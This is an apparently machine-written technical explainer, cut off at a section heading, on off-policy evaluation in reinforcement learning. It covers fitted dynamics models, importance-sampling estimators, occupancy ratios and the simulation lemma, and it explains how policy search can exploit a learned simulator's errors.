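# Off-policy evaluation with learned dynamics models, and how agents exploit the errors of learned simulators

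## Judging and training a policy without running it

Off-policy evaluation is the task of estimating how well a decision rule would perform, using only records that a different rule produced. It is a problem in reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning concerned with choosing a sequence of actions to collect as much reward as possible. One approach starts by fitting a dynamics model, a statistical model of how the world responds to each action, to the records. The new rule is then run in that model rather than in the world. Engineers can also search for the rule that performs best in the model. It is harder to determine what the real records can still establish about a rule found this way, and this question connects evaluation with search.

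Reinforcement learning ordinarily works by repeatedly running the current rule, recording what happens and adjusting the rule. Levine, Kumar and colleagues (2020), in *Offline Reinforcement Learning*, point out that each round can be expensive, as with robots or teaching software, or dangerous, as with driving and health care. Online shops face a milder version of the problem, since every trial exposes real customers to a rule that may be poor. An agent that practises on live websites is slow to train and may do things nobody can undo. The survey *World Models* (2026) lists web navigation and text games, alongside robotic manipulation, as areas where researchers have trained models of the environment. Such settings often already have records of past decisions, and researchers have studied how to learn rules from such records. But Zhang, Paine and colleagues (2021), in *Autoregressive Dynamics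 Models for Offline Policy Evaluation and Optimization*, observed that researchers typically scored the resulting rules by running them, which doesn't help where running them is the problem.

### States, actions and returns

The standard mathematical setting is the Markov decision process. A *state* s describes the situation at one step, and an *action* a is what the decision-maker does there. In an example from *Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (Chen, Chi and colleagues, 2026), the state is a patient's condition and the action is the choice of medication. The *transition probability* P(s′|s,a) is the chance that the next state will be s′ after action a in state s. The *reward* r(s,a) is a numerical score for the immediate result. "Markov" means that once the current state and action are known, earlier history doesn't help predict the next state. Real records seldom meet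 this condition exactly, because they contain observations, such as a few laboratory values, rather than the patient's whole condition. Prudencio, Maximo and Colombini (2023), in *A Survey on Offline Reinforcement Learning*, note that most work in the field treats the observations as the state anyway.

A *policy* π is the decision rule: π(a|s) is the probability of taking action a in state s. Running a policy from some starting state yields a sequence of states, actions and rewards, and the *return* is the sum of those rewards with later ones counting for less:

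G = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

The *discount* γ is a number between 0 and 1. With γ = 0.99, a reward of 1 is worth 0.86 if it arrives after 15 steps and 0.84 after 17 (Murphy 2025, *Reinforcement Learning*). The effective horizon, 1/(1−γ), is roughly the number of steps whose rewards matter. At γ = 0.99 it is 100, so if every reward lies between 0 and 1, the return cannot exceed 100. The *value* of a policy, J(π), is its expected return, the average over all the sequences the policy could produce.

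Each of those sequences has a probability, and its form matters for everything that follows. Writing d₀ for the distribution of starting states, the probability of a sequence is

d₀(s₀) · π(a₀|s₀) · P(s₁|s₀,a₀) · π(a₁|s₁) · P(s₂|s₁,a₁) · …

The factors alternate between the policy, π, and the environment's dynamics, P. An analyst who has specified a new policy knows every π factor exactly but doesn't know the P factors. The analyst can either avoid P, by multiplying logged outcomes by importance weights that correct for the change of policy, or estimate P and use the estimate instead.

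### The log, and a small example

The *log* is a fixed collection of transitions (s, a, r, s′), gathered before the analysis begins. The *behaviour policy*, π_b, chose the actions in the log. The *target policy*, π_e, is the one whose value the analyst wants to know. Off-policy evaluation estimates that value, J(π_e), from the log. The behaviour policy may be a hospital's usual practice or an old piece of software, and often nobody has recorded its action probabilities. Zhang and colleagues assumed no access to it in their experiments. For the methods that needed it, they trained a policy to imitate the logged actions as a substitute.

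The log limits what anyone can learn. Prudencio and colleagues explain that a new policy may lead to states the log contains no information about. It may also lead to states the log contains very little information about, and this second case is the clearest to show with a small example.

Suppose a log contains 100 one-step episodes, all starting from the same state. The behaviour policy takes action A with probability 0.5 and each of ten rare actions, B1 to B10, with probability 0.05. In this log, A appears 50 times and each rare action appears five times. Action A always gives a reward of 0.5. A rare action leads either to a good state with a reward of 1 or to a bad state with a reward of 0. The true probability of reaching the good state is 0.3 for all ten, so each rare action has an expected reward of 0.3 and A is the best choice. The analyst does not know this. In the log, B1 reached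 the good state in three of its five episodes.

A one-step problem has no discounting and no chain of predictions. The rewards of the states are known, so the only thing left to estimate is a transition probability for each rare action.

### Fitting the model and running it forward

The usual way to estimate transition probabilities is *maximum likelihood*, which chooses the model P̂ that makes the logged transitions most probable. For B1, the probability of one particular sequence of three successes and two failures is p³(1−p)², where p is the chance of success. This is largest at p = 0.6, where it is about 0.035, more than twice its value of about 0.013 at the true p of 0.3. The fitted model therefore gives B1 a success probability of 0.6. The fitting procedure worked correctly, but five tries are too few to distinguish 0.6 from 0.3 with any confidence.

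The same reasoning covers any problem with a finite list of states and actions. Let n(s,a) be the number of times the log shows action a in state s, and n(s,a,s′) the number of those times that s′ came next. Maximum likelihood picks the probabilities that maximise the sum of n(s,a,s′) · log P̂(s′|s,a), under the condition that the probabilities for each s and a add up to 1. At the maximum, the ratio of count to probability must be equal for all the next states that occur, so the probabilities are proportional to the counts:

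P̂(s′|s,a) = n(s,a,s′) / n(s,a)

Where the log has no visits, the formula gives zero divided by zero, and the analyst has to choose the transition probabilities. *Optimal Uniform OPE and Model-based Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2021) spreads the probability evenly over all states. *On the Sample Complexity of Vanilla Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2023) has a state without any samples lead back to itself with probability γ. Both conventions are reasonable for a proof, but neither is based on data, so the simulated value of a policy that visits such states depends partly on the analyst's choice.

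Rewards may also have to be estimated, though this is usually the lesser problem. *The Curse of Passive Data Collection in Batch Reinforcement Learning* (2021) notes that learning the rewards accurately takes fewer samples than learning the transitions, and like many theoretical papers it assumes that the rewards are known.

Counting stops being practical when there are many states. A problem with 1,000 states and 10 actions already has ten million transition probabilities, and a robot's joint angles vary continuously, so that the same state may never occur twice. A neural network then takes the place of the table. In the common design it receives the current state and action, and outputs a mean and a variance for each number that makes up the next state. The training loss is the negative log-likelihood,

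ℓ(θ) = −Σ log P̂_θ(s′|s,a),

where θ stands for the network's parameters and the sum runs over the log. With a bell-shaped (Gaussian) distribution, each term comes down to the squared prediction error divided by twice the predicted variance, plus a penalty that grows with the variance. A network can thus reduce its loss by predicting well, or by giving a wide spread where prediction is hard.

Maximum likelihood finds the best model in the family the engineer has chosen, but the family itself can be wrong. The common design assumes that the components of the next state are independent given the current state and action. Zhang and colleagues instead predicted the components one at a time, feeding each prediction into the next, so that the model could represent two joints that move together. They compared the two designs on nine simulated control tasks, with logs of 40,000 to 3 million transitions,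 and the one-at-a-time models had better likelihood on held-out transitions in all nine. The held-out transitions come from the same log as the training data, so a good score is evidence about the model's accuracy where the log has data, and much weaker evidence about its accuracy elsewhere.

Once fitted, the model can stand in for the world. Zhang and colleagues set out the procedure. Draw a starting state; draw an action from the target policy; draw the next state and reward from the model; multiply the reward by the appropriate power of γ and add it to a running total; continue from the new state until the horizon. This is one *rollout*. The average total over many rollouts is an estimate of the policy's value. A dynamics model run in this way, on its own predictions, is a *learned simulator*, and many papers use the name "world model" for it. For a small problem no sampling is necessary,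 because the value in the model is the solution of a set of linear equations, one for each state:

V̂(s) = Σ_a π_e(a|s) · [ r(s,a) + γ Σ_s′ P̂(s′|s,a) · V̂(s′) ]

Ĵ(π) denotes a policy's value in the fitted model, and J(π) its value in the world. Averaging more rollouts brings the estimate closer to Ĵ(π_e) but does not reduce the gap between Ĵ(π_e) and J(π_e). The standard error often reported beside a simulated value therefore covers the randomness of the rollouts but not the error of the model. In the example, a million simulated tries of B1 would give an estimate of 0.6 with a very small standard error.

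### Scoring one policy, or searching for the best

The first use of a fitted model is to score a policy fixed in advance, such as a committee's draft treatment guideline or a controller from another project. The output is a single number, Ĵ(π_e). Zhang and colleagues concentrated on this use because it isolates the dynamics model's contribution, whereas the result of a policy search also depends on many other choices.

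The second use is to search for the policy with the highest score:

π̂ = the policy π that maximises Ĵ(π)

Chen and colleagues describe this as fitting a model and then optimising as if it were accurate, which control theorists call certainty equivalence. *A View of the Certainty-Equivalence Method for PAC RL* (2025) studies the simplest version, which builds the table of counts and then computes the policy that is exactly optimal for that table. A standard method for the second step is value iteration, which starts from a guess at the value of every state and action, then repeatedly replaces each value with the immediate reward plus the discounted value of the best next action, averaged over the next states in the model. Each pass reduces the error to at most γ times its previous size. The resulting policy is optimal for P̂ but may perform poorly under P.

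For larger problems, engineers run an ordinary reinforcement-learning algorithm on simulated rollouts. Murphy describes a recent example, DreamerV4, whose developers trained a video model on 2,500 hours of people playing Minecraft. They first trained the policy to imitate the players, then improved it entirely inside the model.

Searching is harder on the model than scoring, partly because of how much of the model has to be right. To score one policy, P̂ needs to be accurate in the states and actions that this policy reaches. If the target policy resembles the behaviour policy, those are the places where the log has the most data. A search compares a great many policies, including some that go where the log is thin, and a serious overestimate for any one of them can decide the outcome. A guarantee for the search therefore usually requires a bound on the error that holds for every candidate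 at once, which is the sense of "uniform" in the title *Optimal Uniform OPE and Model-based Offline Reinforcement Learning*. Suppose Ĵ(π) is within ε of J(π) for every policy, and let π* be the policy that is truly best. Then

J(π̂) ≥ Ĵ(π̂) − ε ≥ Ĵ(π*) − ε ≥ J(π*) − 2ε

and the search loses at most 2ε. The middle step holds because π̂ has the highest score in the model. If the bound fails for even one policy, the argument no longer goes through, since that policy may be the one the search returns.

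Model errors do more harm when the model is used to choose among policies, because they raise some policies' scores and lower others', and a search for the highest score favours policies whose scores were raised. Prudencio and colleagues note that it is hard to tell good behaviour from lucky behaviour when outcomes are random. In the example, the model correctly gives the policy "always take A" a score of 0.5, so the error on B1 does no harm to an analyst who asks only about that policy. An analyst who asks for the best policy will not get A, because the model gives B1 a score of 0.6. Model exploitation is the term for a policy scoring well because of the simulator's errors.

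Engineers can partly correct this problem if they can keep collecting real data as the policy changes. Murphy describes the usual arrangement as a game between two players. One adjusts the policy to raise its value in the model, and the other adjusts the model to predict well on the states and actions that the current policy visits in the real world. If the policy moves somewhere the model is wrong, the next batch of real data comes from there and the model improves. With a fixed log, no new data arrive to correct the model, however far the new policy moves from the states and actions that the behaviour policy visited.

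A search only needs the policies in the right order, so a model that overrated every policy by the same amount would give wrong values but still pick the right policy. The analyst can't count on such even errors when one action has fifty records behind it and another has five. Nor can the analyst use Ĵ(π̂) to evaluate the policy that the search returned. The model's errors influenced the choice of π̂, which they don't do for a policy fixed in advance, and running π̂ through the same model again reproduces them.

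## Reweighting logged actions

An analyst who doesn't trust a fitted model can evaluate a policy without one. The logged outcomes are real, but the behaviour policy chose the actions, so some outcomes appear more or less often than they would under the target policy. *Importance sampling* corrects for this by multiplying each logged outcome by an importance weight and averaging the results. The weight is the outcome's probability under the target policy divided by its probability under the behaviour policy.

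In the one-step example with action A and the rare actions B1 to B10, the policy "always take A" chooses A with probability 1 and the behaviour policy chose it with probability 0.5, so each A episode gets a weight of 2 and every other episode a weight of 0. The weighted average over the 100 episodes is 50 × 2 × 0.5 / 100 = 0.5, which is correct. For "always take B1", each B1 episode gets a weight of 1/0.05 = 20, and the three successes give 3 × 20 × 1 / 100 = 0.6, the same wrong answer the fitted model gave. Weighting corrects for how rarely the behaviour policy tried B1, but not for the luck of those five tries. The agreement between the two estimates doesn't support the model, because both come from the same five episodes that made B1 look best.

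### Why the dynamics cancel

With more than one step, the weight applies to a whole *trajectory* τ, the full sequence of states and actions in one logged episode. Its probability under the behaviour policy is

p_b(τ) = d₀(s₀) · π_b(a₀|s₀) · P(s₁|s₀,a₀) · π_b(a₁|s₁) · P(s₂|s₁,a₁) · … · π_b(a_T|s_T)

and under the target policy it is

p_e(τ) = d₀(s₀) · π_e(a₀|s₀) · P(s₁|s₀,a₀) · π_e(a₁|s₁) · P(s₂|s₁,a₁) · … · π_e(a_T|s_T)

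The starting probability and every transition probability appear in both lines. They cancel in the ratio, which leaves only the action ratios:

w(τ) = p_e(τ) / p_b(τ) = [π_e(a₀|s₀) / π_b(a₀|s₀)] · … · [π_e(a_T|s_T) / π_b(a_T|s_T)]

The ordinary importance-sampling estimate from n logged trajectories with returns G₁ to G_n is

J_IS = (1/n) Σᵢ w(τᵢ) · Gᵢ

This estimate is *unbiased*, meaning that its average over all the logs the behaviour policy could have produced is the true value:

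Σ_τ p_b(τ) · [p_e(τ) / p_b(τ)] · G(τ) = Σ_τ p_e(τ) · G(τ) = J(π_e)

The analyst does not need to know P. The states do not have to be Markov either, because a transition probability that depended on the entire history would still appear in both lines and cancel.

The cancellation requires the dynamics to be the same in the log and in deployment. Wang, Gao and Zha (2020), in *Reliable Off-policy Evaluation for Reinforcement Learning*, give an example where they may differ, in which researchers test a medicine on young, healthy people and doctors later give it to the elderly. Reweighting also requires correct action probabilities. If a doctor chose treatments partly based on something missing from the record, ratios computed from the record will be wrong. The weights correct only for the change of policy, so they can't correct a fitted model's errors. Correcting those takes a different weight,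 the transition ratio P/P̂.

### When the log lacks an action

The derivation divides by π_b(a|s), so it needs a *coverage condition*. In every state the target policy can reach, the behaviour policy must give some probability to every action the target policy might take. If this condition fails, the formula still returns a number, but its expected value is the sum of p_e(τ) · G(τ) over only the trajectories that the behaviour policy could produce, as if all the others had a return of zero.

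Suppose the behaviour policy never takes another action, C, and the target policy chooses A or C with equal probability. The ratio for A is 0.5/0.5 = 1, and the estimate is 50 × 1 × 0.5 / 100 = 0.25, whatever C's reward is. This kind of error makes the estimate too low if rewards can't be negative, and too high if they are penalties, in which case a policy can score well by taking actions that aren't in the log. A simple check is to compute the average weight, which is 0.5 here but should be close to 1 in a large log with full coverage.

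### Per-decision and self-normalised weights

The ordinary estimator multiplies the whole return by the whole product of ratios. An action at step 19 therefore changes the weight on the reward at step 0, which that action could not have affected. The *per-decision* form, also called step-wise, weights each reward only by the ratios up to its own step:

J_PD = (1/n) Σᵢ Σ_t γᵗ · w₀:ₜ · rₜ

where w₀:ₜ is the product of the action ratios from step 0 to step t in trajectory i. Leaving out the later ratios does not change the expected value, because each of them averages to 1 under the behaviour policy: Σ_a π_b(a|s) · π_e(a|s)/π_b(a|s) = Σ_a π_e(a|s) = 1. Liu, Tang and colleagues (2018), in *Breaking the Curse of Horizon*, describe the step as replacing the full weight by its average given the trajectory so far. The estimate remains unbiased. Each term varies less than before, and the total usually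 does too.

The *self-normalised* form, which many papers call weighted importance sampling, divides by the sum of the weights instead of by n:

J_SN = Σᵢ w(τᵢ) · Gᵢ / Σᵢ w(τᵢ)

The result is a weighted average of logged returns, so unlike the ordinary estimate, it can't fall outside their range. This usually reduces the variance a good deal but adds some bias. With a single logged trajectory, the weight cancels and the estimate is just that trajectory's return, whose expected value is close to the behaviour policy's value rather than the target policy's. The bias shrinks as the log grows. Self-normalising doesn't solve the coverage problem either. For the policy that mixes A and C, it returns 0.5, as if C were exactly as good as A.

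An analyst can combine the two changes by normalising the weights separately at each step. Liu and colleagues note that this combination often performs best of the four variants. They omitted the unnormalised forms from their experiments because those generally perform much worse.

### How the variance grows with the number of steps

Suppose the behaviour policy chooses between two actions with equal probability at each of 20 steps, and the target policy is deterministic. A logged trajectory gets a non-zero weight only if all 20 of its actions match the target policy's, which happens with probability 1/2²⁰, or about one in a million. A matching trajectory has a weight of 2²⁰ = 1,048,576.

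With 10,000 logged trajectories, there is about a 1% chance that even one matches. The ordinary estimate is therefore zero about 99% of the time, and otherwise it is typically about 105 times the return of the one matching trajectory. It is unbiased only in the sense that these outcomes average to the right value. If every return were exactly 1, a standard error of 0.1 would require about 105 million trajectories. The per-decision form uses more of the same log, because it can use a reward at an early step as long as the actions up to that step match. About 312 of the 10,000 trajectories match on the first five actions and about ten match on the first ten, but it is unlikely that any match on the first sixteen.

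The same problem arises more slowly with stochastic policies. If the target policy takes one of the two actions with probability 0.6, the ratios are 1.2 and 0.8, and their average square is 1.04. The average squared weight is 1.04²⁰, or about 2.2, after 20 steps, which is harmless, but it reaches about 2,550 after 200 steps. Liu and colleagues named this exponential growth the "curse of horizon" and observed that self-normalising does not remove it in general.

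*Effective sample size* expresses the damage as a number of trajectories. If the returns all have the same variance σ², whatever their weights, the variance of their weighted average is σ² · Σw² / (Σw)². An unweighted average of m returns has variance σ²/m. Setting the two equal gives

ESS = (Σᵢ wᵢ)² / Σᵢ wᵢ²

Five trajectories with weights 4, 0.5, 0.3, 0.2 and 0 have a sum of 5 and a sum of squares of 16.38, so the effective sample size is 25/16.38, or about 1.5. Five equal weights would give 5. For "always take B1" in the earlier example, the log has five weights of 20 and 95 weights of 0, so the effective sample size is 100²/2,000 = 5. Reporting this alongside the estimated value of 0.6 makes the estimate much less convincing.

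When the average weight is 1, the effective sample size of a very large log is close to n divided by the average squared weight. By this formula, 10,000 trajectories from the 0.6 policy have an effective sample size of about 4,600 after 20 steps and about 4 after 200. The value computed from an actual log may be higher, because the rare trajectories with the largest weights are the most likely to be missing from it. A high effective sample size also doesn't show that the log covers the target policy's actions. For example, the policy that mixes A and C has an effective sample size of 50 on a log with no record of C.

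### Estimating the behaviour policy from the same log

When the true action probabilities are missing, an analyst can estimate the behaviour policy from the log. Hanna, Niekum and Stone (2019), in *Importance Sampling Policy Evaluation with an Estimated Behavior Policy*, found that this estimate often gives a more accurate answer than the true probabilities, provided it comes from the same log that the analyst is reweighting.

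The one-step example shows why. Suppose A had by chance come up 55 times in the 100 episodes instead of 50. With the true probability of 0.5, each A episode has a weight of 2, and the estimate for "always take A" is 55 × 2 × 0.5 / 100 = 0.55, although the reward for A is always 0.5. With the observed frequency of 0.55 in place of the true probability, the weight is 1/0.55 and the estimate is exactly 0.5. The observed frequency gives the better estimate because it corrects for how often the behaviour policy took A in this log, rather than how often it takes A on average.

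This method corrects only for luck in the choice of actions. Hanna and colleagues point out that correcting for luck in the next states and rewards would require their true frequencies, which are normally unknown. So B1, with three successes in five tries, still gets a value of 0.6.

*Demystifying the Paradox of Importance Sampling with an Estimated History-Dependent Behavior Policy* (Zhou, Hanna and colleagues, 2025) explains the improvement algebraically. In a one-step problem, using estimated action probabilities is equivalent to predicting each action's reward from its logged average and then adding a weighted correction for the prediction errors. When the probabilities are estimated from simple counts, these corrections sum to zero. The estimate is then the sum of the actions' average logged rewards, each weighted by the target policy's probability of taking that action. A fitted model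 would give the same value.

Hanna and colleagues tested the method by measuring mean squared error, which combines bias and variance. On a 4 × 4 grid world, averaged over 100 trials, estimated probabilities lowered the error of ordinary importance sampling, of the self-normalised form and of a doubly robust estimator, which also uses estimated values. Probabilities estimated from a separate set of trajectories gave worse results than the true ones when data were scarce, and no better results when data were plentiful. This supports their explanation, because a separate data set does not show which actions happened to be over-represented in the log. In a task with continuous movement, the method improved the ordinary and per-decision forms but made little difference to the self-normalised form.

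They also used neural networks to estimate the behaviour policy in two simulated robot tasks, Hopper and HalfCheetah, with 400 trajectories per estimate and 200 repetitions. The network that predicted held-out actions best gave a lower error than the true probabilities in both tasks, though the difference was not statistically significant in HalfCheetah. In Hopper, though, a smaller network that predicted the actions less well gave about 25% less error in the policy's value than the best-predicting network.

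Letting the estimated behaviour policy depend on past states and actions can help, even when the true policy depends only on the current state. The log may contain chance patterns across several steps, and an estimate that includes the history can correct for them too. In a five-step problem, including the history helped only with a lot of data. With small and medium logs, only the estimate without history did better than the true probabilities.

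Zhou and colleagues later proved that estimating the behaviour policy from a longer history reduces the variance in large samples but increases the bias in small ones. Their upper bound on the bias shrinks with the number of trajectories as n^(−3/2), faster than the variance, but includes a factor of C^(2T), where C is the largest possible action ratio and T is the number of steps. With C = 2 and T = 20, that factor is about 10¹². The actual bias may be far smaller than the bound, but estimating the behaviour policy doesn't remove the problem of long horizons.

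### Occupancy ratios

Everything so far weights a trajectory, or the beginning of one, by a product of ratios. Liu and colleagues proposed weighting single steps instead. A policy's *occupancy* d(s) is the share of its time that it spends in state s, with later steps discounted:

d_e(s) = (1−γ) · Σ_t γᵗ · Pr(sₜ = s under π_e)

A policy's value depends only on how often it visits each state and what it does there, so it is possible to write the value as an average over the individual steps in the log:

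J(π_e) = 1/(1−γ) · E_log[ ω(s) · π_e(a|s)/π_b(a|s) · r ], where ω(s) = d_e(s) / d_b(s)

Here d_b(s) is the share of the log's steps in state s. The product ω(s) · π_e(a|s)/π_b(a|s) is the *occupancy ratio*, which is how often the target policy visits a state-action pair divided by how often that pair appears in the log. It contains one action ratio, however long the trajectory is.

The analyst can count d_b in the log but has no data from the target policy with which to count d_e. What makes the method possible is a balance equation. The target policy's presence in any state s′ must come either from starting there or from arriving from somewhere else. Wang and colleagues write this in terms of quantities from the log:

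ω(s′) · d_b(s′) = (1−γ) · d₀(s′) + γ · Σ_{s,a} d_b(s,a,s′) · [π_e(a|s)/π_b(a|s)] · ω(s)

where d_b(s,a,s′) is the share of logged steps that went from s to s′ by action a. There is one such equation for each state, and ω is the only unknown. The transition probabilities enter only through the transitions in the log, so there is no separate dynamics model.

A version of the 20-step example shows how much this can help. There are two states, X and Y, and two actions, "stay" and "switch". Every episode starts in X, the target policy always stays, and γ is 0.9. The behaviour policy chooses at random, and half the logged steps are in each state. Staying in X then accounts for a quarter of all logged steps, with an action ratio of 2. The equation for X is 0.5 · ω(X) = 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.25 × 2 × ω(X), which gives ω(X) = 2, and the equation for Y gives ω(Y) = 0. Every logged "stay" in X therefore gets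 a weight of 2 × 2 = 4, and every other step gets 0. A log of 10,000 trajectories almost certainly has none with 20 stays in a row, but it has many single stays, which the balance equation in effect joins.

Joining steps from different trajectories is valid only if the states are Markov. If X stood for two situations that the record doesn't distinguish, the weights would mix steps with different futures and bias the estimate, whereas trajectory weights would still be valid. This is a strong assumption for records such as hospital data. However, Liu and colleagues cite proofs that, in the worst case, any estimator's error must grow exponentially with the horizon, so doing better requires some assumption of this kind about the problem's structure. Adding history back in helps trajectory weights, but Zhou and colleagues proved that it increases the large-sample error of occupancy-ratio estimates.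 In their simulations of balancing a pole on a cart, the error rose steadily with the length of the history.

With continuous states, the balance equation can't be checked one state at a time. Liu and colleagues instead multiply both sides by a test function f(s′) and sum over states. The true ω satisfies the resulting equation for every f. Their method searches for the ω that minimizes the largest violation over a class of test functions. If the class is too narrow, a wrong ω can satisfy the equation for every f in it. If the class includes the target policy's true value function, the largest violation is an upper bound on the error in the policy's value, up to the factor 1/(1−γ), because Liu and colleagues measure value as an average reward per step.

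The experiments used a taxi simulation with 2,000 states, a pendulum with continuous states and a traffic-light simulator. In the taxi task, the method's estimates were almost as accurate as those from running the target policy, and more accurate than those from trajectory weighting or a fitted table of transition probabilities. As trajectories got longer, the method became more accurate, while the standard weighted estimators became less accurate.

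### From min-max searches to fitted ratios

The method of Liu and colleagues still needs the behaviour policy's action probabilities. *DualDICE* (2019) introduced a way to do without them, and a family of related methods with "DICE" in their names followed. It looks for a function ν(s,a) that minimises

½ · E_log[x(s,a)²] − (1−γ) · E[ν(s₀,a₀)], where x(s,a) = ν(s,a) − γ · E[ν(s′,a′)]

with a₀ and a′ drawn from the target policy. The differences x telescope along a trajectory, so the second term equals the average of x over the target policy's occupancy. The objective is then ½ · E_log[x²] − E_target[x], and its minimum is at x(s,a) = d_e(s,a)/d_log(s,a), exactly the occupancy ratio. All it requires is the log, some starting states and the target policy.

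The square contains an expectation over next states, but the log has only one next state per step, so the usual remedy is to train a second function against the first. This kind of training can converge to poor solutions. *Offline Policy Evaluation via Mixed Bellman Residuals and Adaptive Critic Representations* (2026) used DualDICE as a comparison method, and some of the estimated ratios were negative, which is impossible for a ratio of two frequencies.

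van der Laan and Kallus (2026), in *Fitted Occupancy-Ratio Evaluation without Bellman Completeness*, avoid the second function altogether. Their method, FORE, starts with a ratio of 1 everywhere. Each round weights the logged steps by the current ratio, takes the recorded next states and draws the target policy's action in each. It then mixes these pairs with starting states in the proportion γ to 1−γ. The new ratio is the density of this mixture relative to the log, and an ordinary supervised-learning method can fit it. With unlimited data and a model class that contains the true ratio, each round reduces the distance to that ratio, measured by relative entropy, to at most γ times what it was. At γ = 0.99 it takes about 460 rounds to guarantee a reduction to 1%.

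Guarantees for the min-max methods typically require test functions rich enough to detect the errors of every candidate ratio, which is hard to verify. FORE avoids this requirement; it is enough for the model class to contain the true ratio or something close to it. Its guarantees still require coverage, and the true ratio must be positive wherever the log has data. A deterministic policy violates this second condition, since its ratio is zero for every action it doesn't take. Van der Laan and Kallus suggest restricting the log to the states and actions that the target policy visits, where these are known. *Fitted Q-Evaluation without Bellman Completeness via Occupancy Weighting* (2025) uses FORE's ratios to weight the regressions in a method that estimates the value of each state and action, so that the fit is best where the target policy goes.

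When the log's coverage is incomplete, van der Laan and Kallus use a variant of FORE to estimate the return that the target policy would collect before it first reaches a state and action outside that coverage. If rewards can't be negative, this return is a lower bound on the policy's value. The method also estimates how much discounted time the policy spends after that point, which limits how far the true value can exceed the bound. Suppose rewards lie between 0 and 1, γ is 0.99 and the policy always leaves the covered region at step 50. The remaining steps could then add anything from 0 to 60.5 to a return whose maximum is 100, and reweighting the log can't narrow that range.

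## How errors in a fitted model become errors in a policy's estimated value

Model-based evaluation runs the target policy in the fitted model P̂ and averages the returns. It produces an estimate even for the part of a policy's run that the log doesn't cover, where reweighting can give only a range. Its main advantage is low variance. In the example with the states X and Y, the log doesn't need to contain a run of 20 stays, because the many single stays are enough to predict what staying does. Every logged transition helps to fit the model, whichever policy produced it. The analyst doesn't need the behaviour policy's action probabilities, and deterministic target policies cause no special difficulty.

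Using a learned model to estimate a policy's value introduces bias. *Bootstrapping with Models* (Hanna, Stone and Niekum, 2017) attributes this bias to the analyst's assumptions where the log has no data, and to model families that don't contain the true dynamics. In the second case, the estimate converges to a wrong value however large the log grows. The analyst can't see either problem in the output, but can tell that a weighted estimate is unreliable when its effective sample size is low.

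### Which errors count

An exact formula connects the errors of the model to the error in a policy's value. Let V(s) be the target policy's value from state s in the world and V̂(s) its value from s in the model, and assume that the rewards are known. The two satisfy the same equation with different transition probabilities:

V(s) = Σ_a π_e(a|s) · [ r(s,a) + γ Σ_s′ P(s′|s,a) · V(s′) ]

V̂(s) = Σ_a π_e(a|s) · [ r(s,a) + γ Σ_s′ P̂(s′|s,a) · V̂(s′) ]

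Subtracting the first from the second removes the rewards. Adding and subtracting γ Σ_s′ P(s′|s,a) · V̂(s′) inside the brackets then gives

V̂(s) − V(s) = Σ_a π_e(a|s) · [ γ · e(s,a) + γ Σ_s′ P(s′|s,a) · (V̂(s′) − V(s′)) ]

where e(s,a) = Σ_s′ [ P̂(s′|s,a) − P(s′|s,a) ] · V̂(s′)

The quantity e(s,a) is the model's one-step error, measured in units of value. It compares the average V̂ of the next state that the model predicts with the average V̂ of the next state that really follows. The last term in the equation is the same difference V̂ − V, one real step later. Substituting the equation into itself again and again therefore gives

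Ĵ(π_e) − J(π_e) = γ · E[e(s₀,a₀)] + γ² · E[e(s₁,a₁)] + γ³ · E[e(s₂,a₂)] + …

where the states and actions are those of the target policy running in the world. Written with the policy's discounted occupancy d_e, this is

Ĵ(π_e) − J(π_e) = γ/(1−γ) · E[e(s,a)], with (s,a) drawn from d_e

The error in the estimated value therefore depends on the model's errors where the target policy goes in the real environment, but the model was fitted to make errors small where the behaviour policy went. Suppose γ is 0.99 and rewards lie between 0 and 1, so values range from 0 to 100. Suppose also that e is 1 on 1% of the logged steps and 0 on the rest. An error of 1 is small, since moving 1% of the probability from a worthless state to a perfect one is enough to cause it. If the target policy visits states and actions as often as they appear in the log, its estimated value is too high by 99 × 0.01, or about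 1. If it spends half its time in the states and actions where e is 1, the estimate is too high by 99 × 0.5, or about 50. The average held-out error on the log is the same in both cases. One remedy is to give more weight, when fitting the model, to the states and actions the target policy visits.

The formula also shows that some errors are harmless. A wrong prediction about something that doesn't affect future reward leaves e at zero, and overestimates in one place can cancel underestimates in another. An analyst can't rely on either effect, because computing e requires the true P.

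### The simulation lemma

A bound on the one-step errors gives a bound on the value. Let δ be the largest share of probability that the model puts on the wrong next states, over all states and actions. Since V̂ lies between 0 and 1/(1−γ), e can't exceed δ/(1−γ) in size, and the formula above gives

|Ĵ(π) − J(π)| ≤ γδ / (1−γ)²

This is the simulation lemma, which Kearns and Singh introduced in 2002 to study how an agent should explore. *A Survey on Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (2022) points out that the bound on value error grows with the square of the effective horizon for transition errors, and that reward errors are much less severe. At γ = 0.99, rewards that are wrong by 0.01 everywhere can shift the value by at most 1, while the lemma's limit for transition probabilities that are wrong by 0.01 is 99 out of a possible 100.

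That second figure is too pessimistic. Lobel and Parr (2024), in *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma*, observe that the usual proof lets the model misplace a fresh share δ of the probability at every step, without keeping track of how much it has already misplaced. With δ = 0.01, the misplaced share would reach 200% after 200 steps. They track the overlap instead, which is the share of probability on which the model and the world still agree about the state. Each step preserves at least 1−δ of it, so at least (1−δ)ᵗ remains after t steps, or 13% after 200. Only the rest can produce a difference in reward, and that difference is at most 1 per step:

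|Ĵ(π) − J(π)| ≤ Σ_t γᵗ · [1 − (1−δ)ᵗ] = γδ / ((1−γ)(1−γ(1−δ)))

For δ = 0.01 and γ = 0.9, the original lemma allows an error of 0.9 out of a possible 10, and the new bound allows 0.83. At γ = 0.99, the original lemma allows 99 out of a possible 100, and the new bound allows about 50.

No smaller bound can hold for every problem. Lobel and Parr prove this with two states that each lead back to themselves, a good one with a reward of 1 and a bad one with a reward of 0. In the model, the good state leads to the bad one with probability δ. The argument also works with the model and the world exchanged, which is the more worrying case. For example, suppose a machine earns 1 per step while it runs and has a 1% chance at each step of breaking down for good. At γ = 0.99, its true value is about 50. A log with 50 steps of the running machine has a 61% chance of containing no breakdown, in which case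 maximum likelihood sets the breakdown probability to zero and the machine's value under the fitted model is 100.

The consequences are worse for policy search, because the limit on its loss is twice the largest error in any policy's value. With errors of about 50, that limit is nearly the entire range. δ is the largest error over all states and actions, so it could be as high as 1 if the log has no data for some of them. Since the bound is already tight, *Theoretical Foundations and Effective Algorithms for Policy-Aware Simulator Learning* (2026) suggests that progress has to come from how engineers fit the model. *A Survey on Model-based Reinforcement Learning* also gives a second version of the lemma with two terms, one for the model's bias and one for how far the target policy departs from the policy that collected the data.

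### Compounding error

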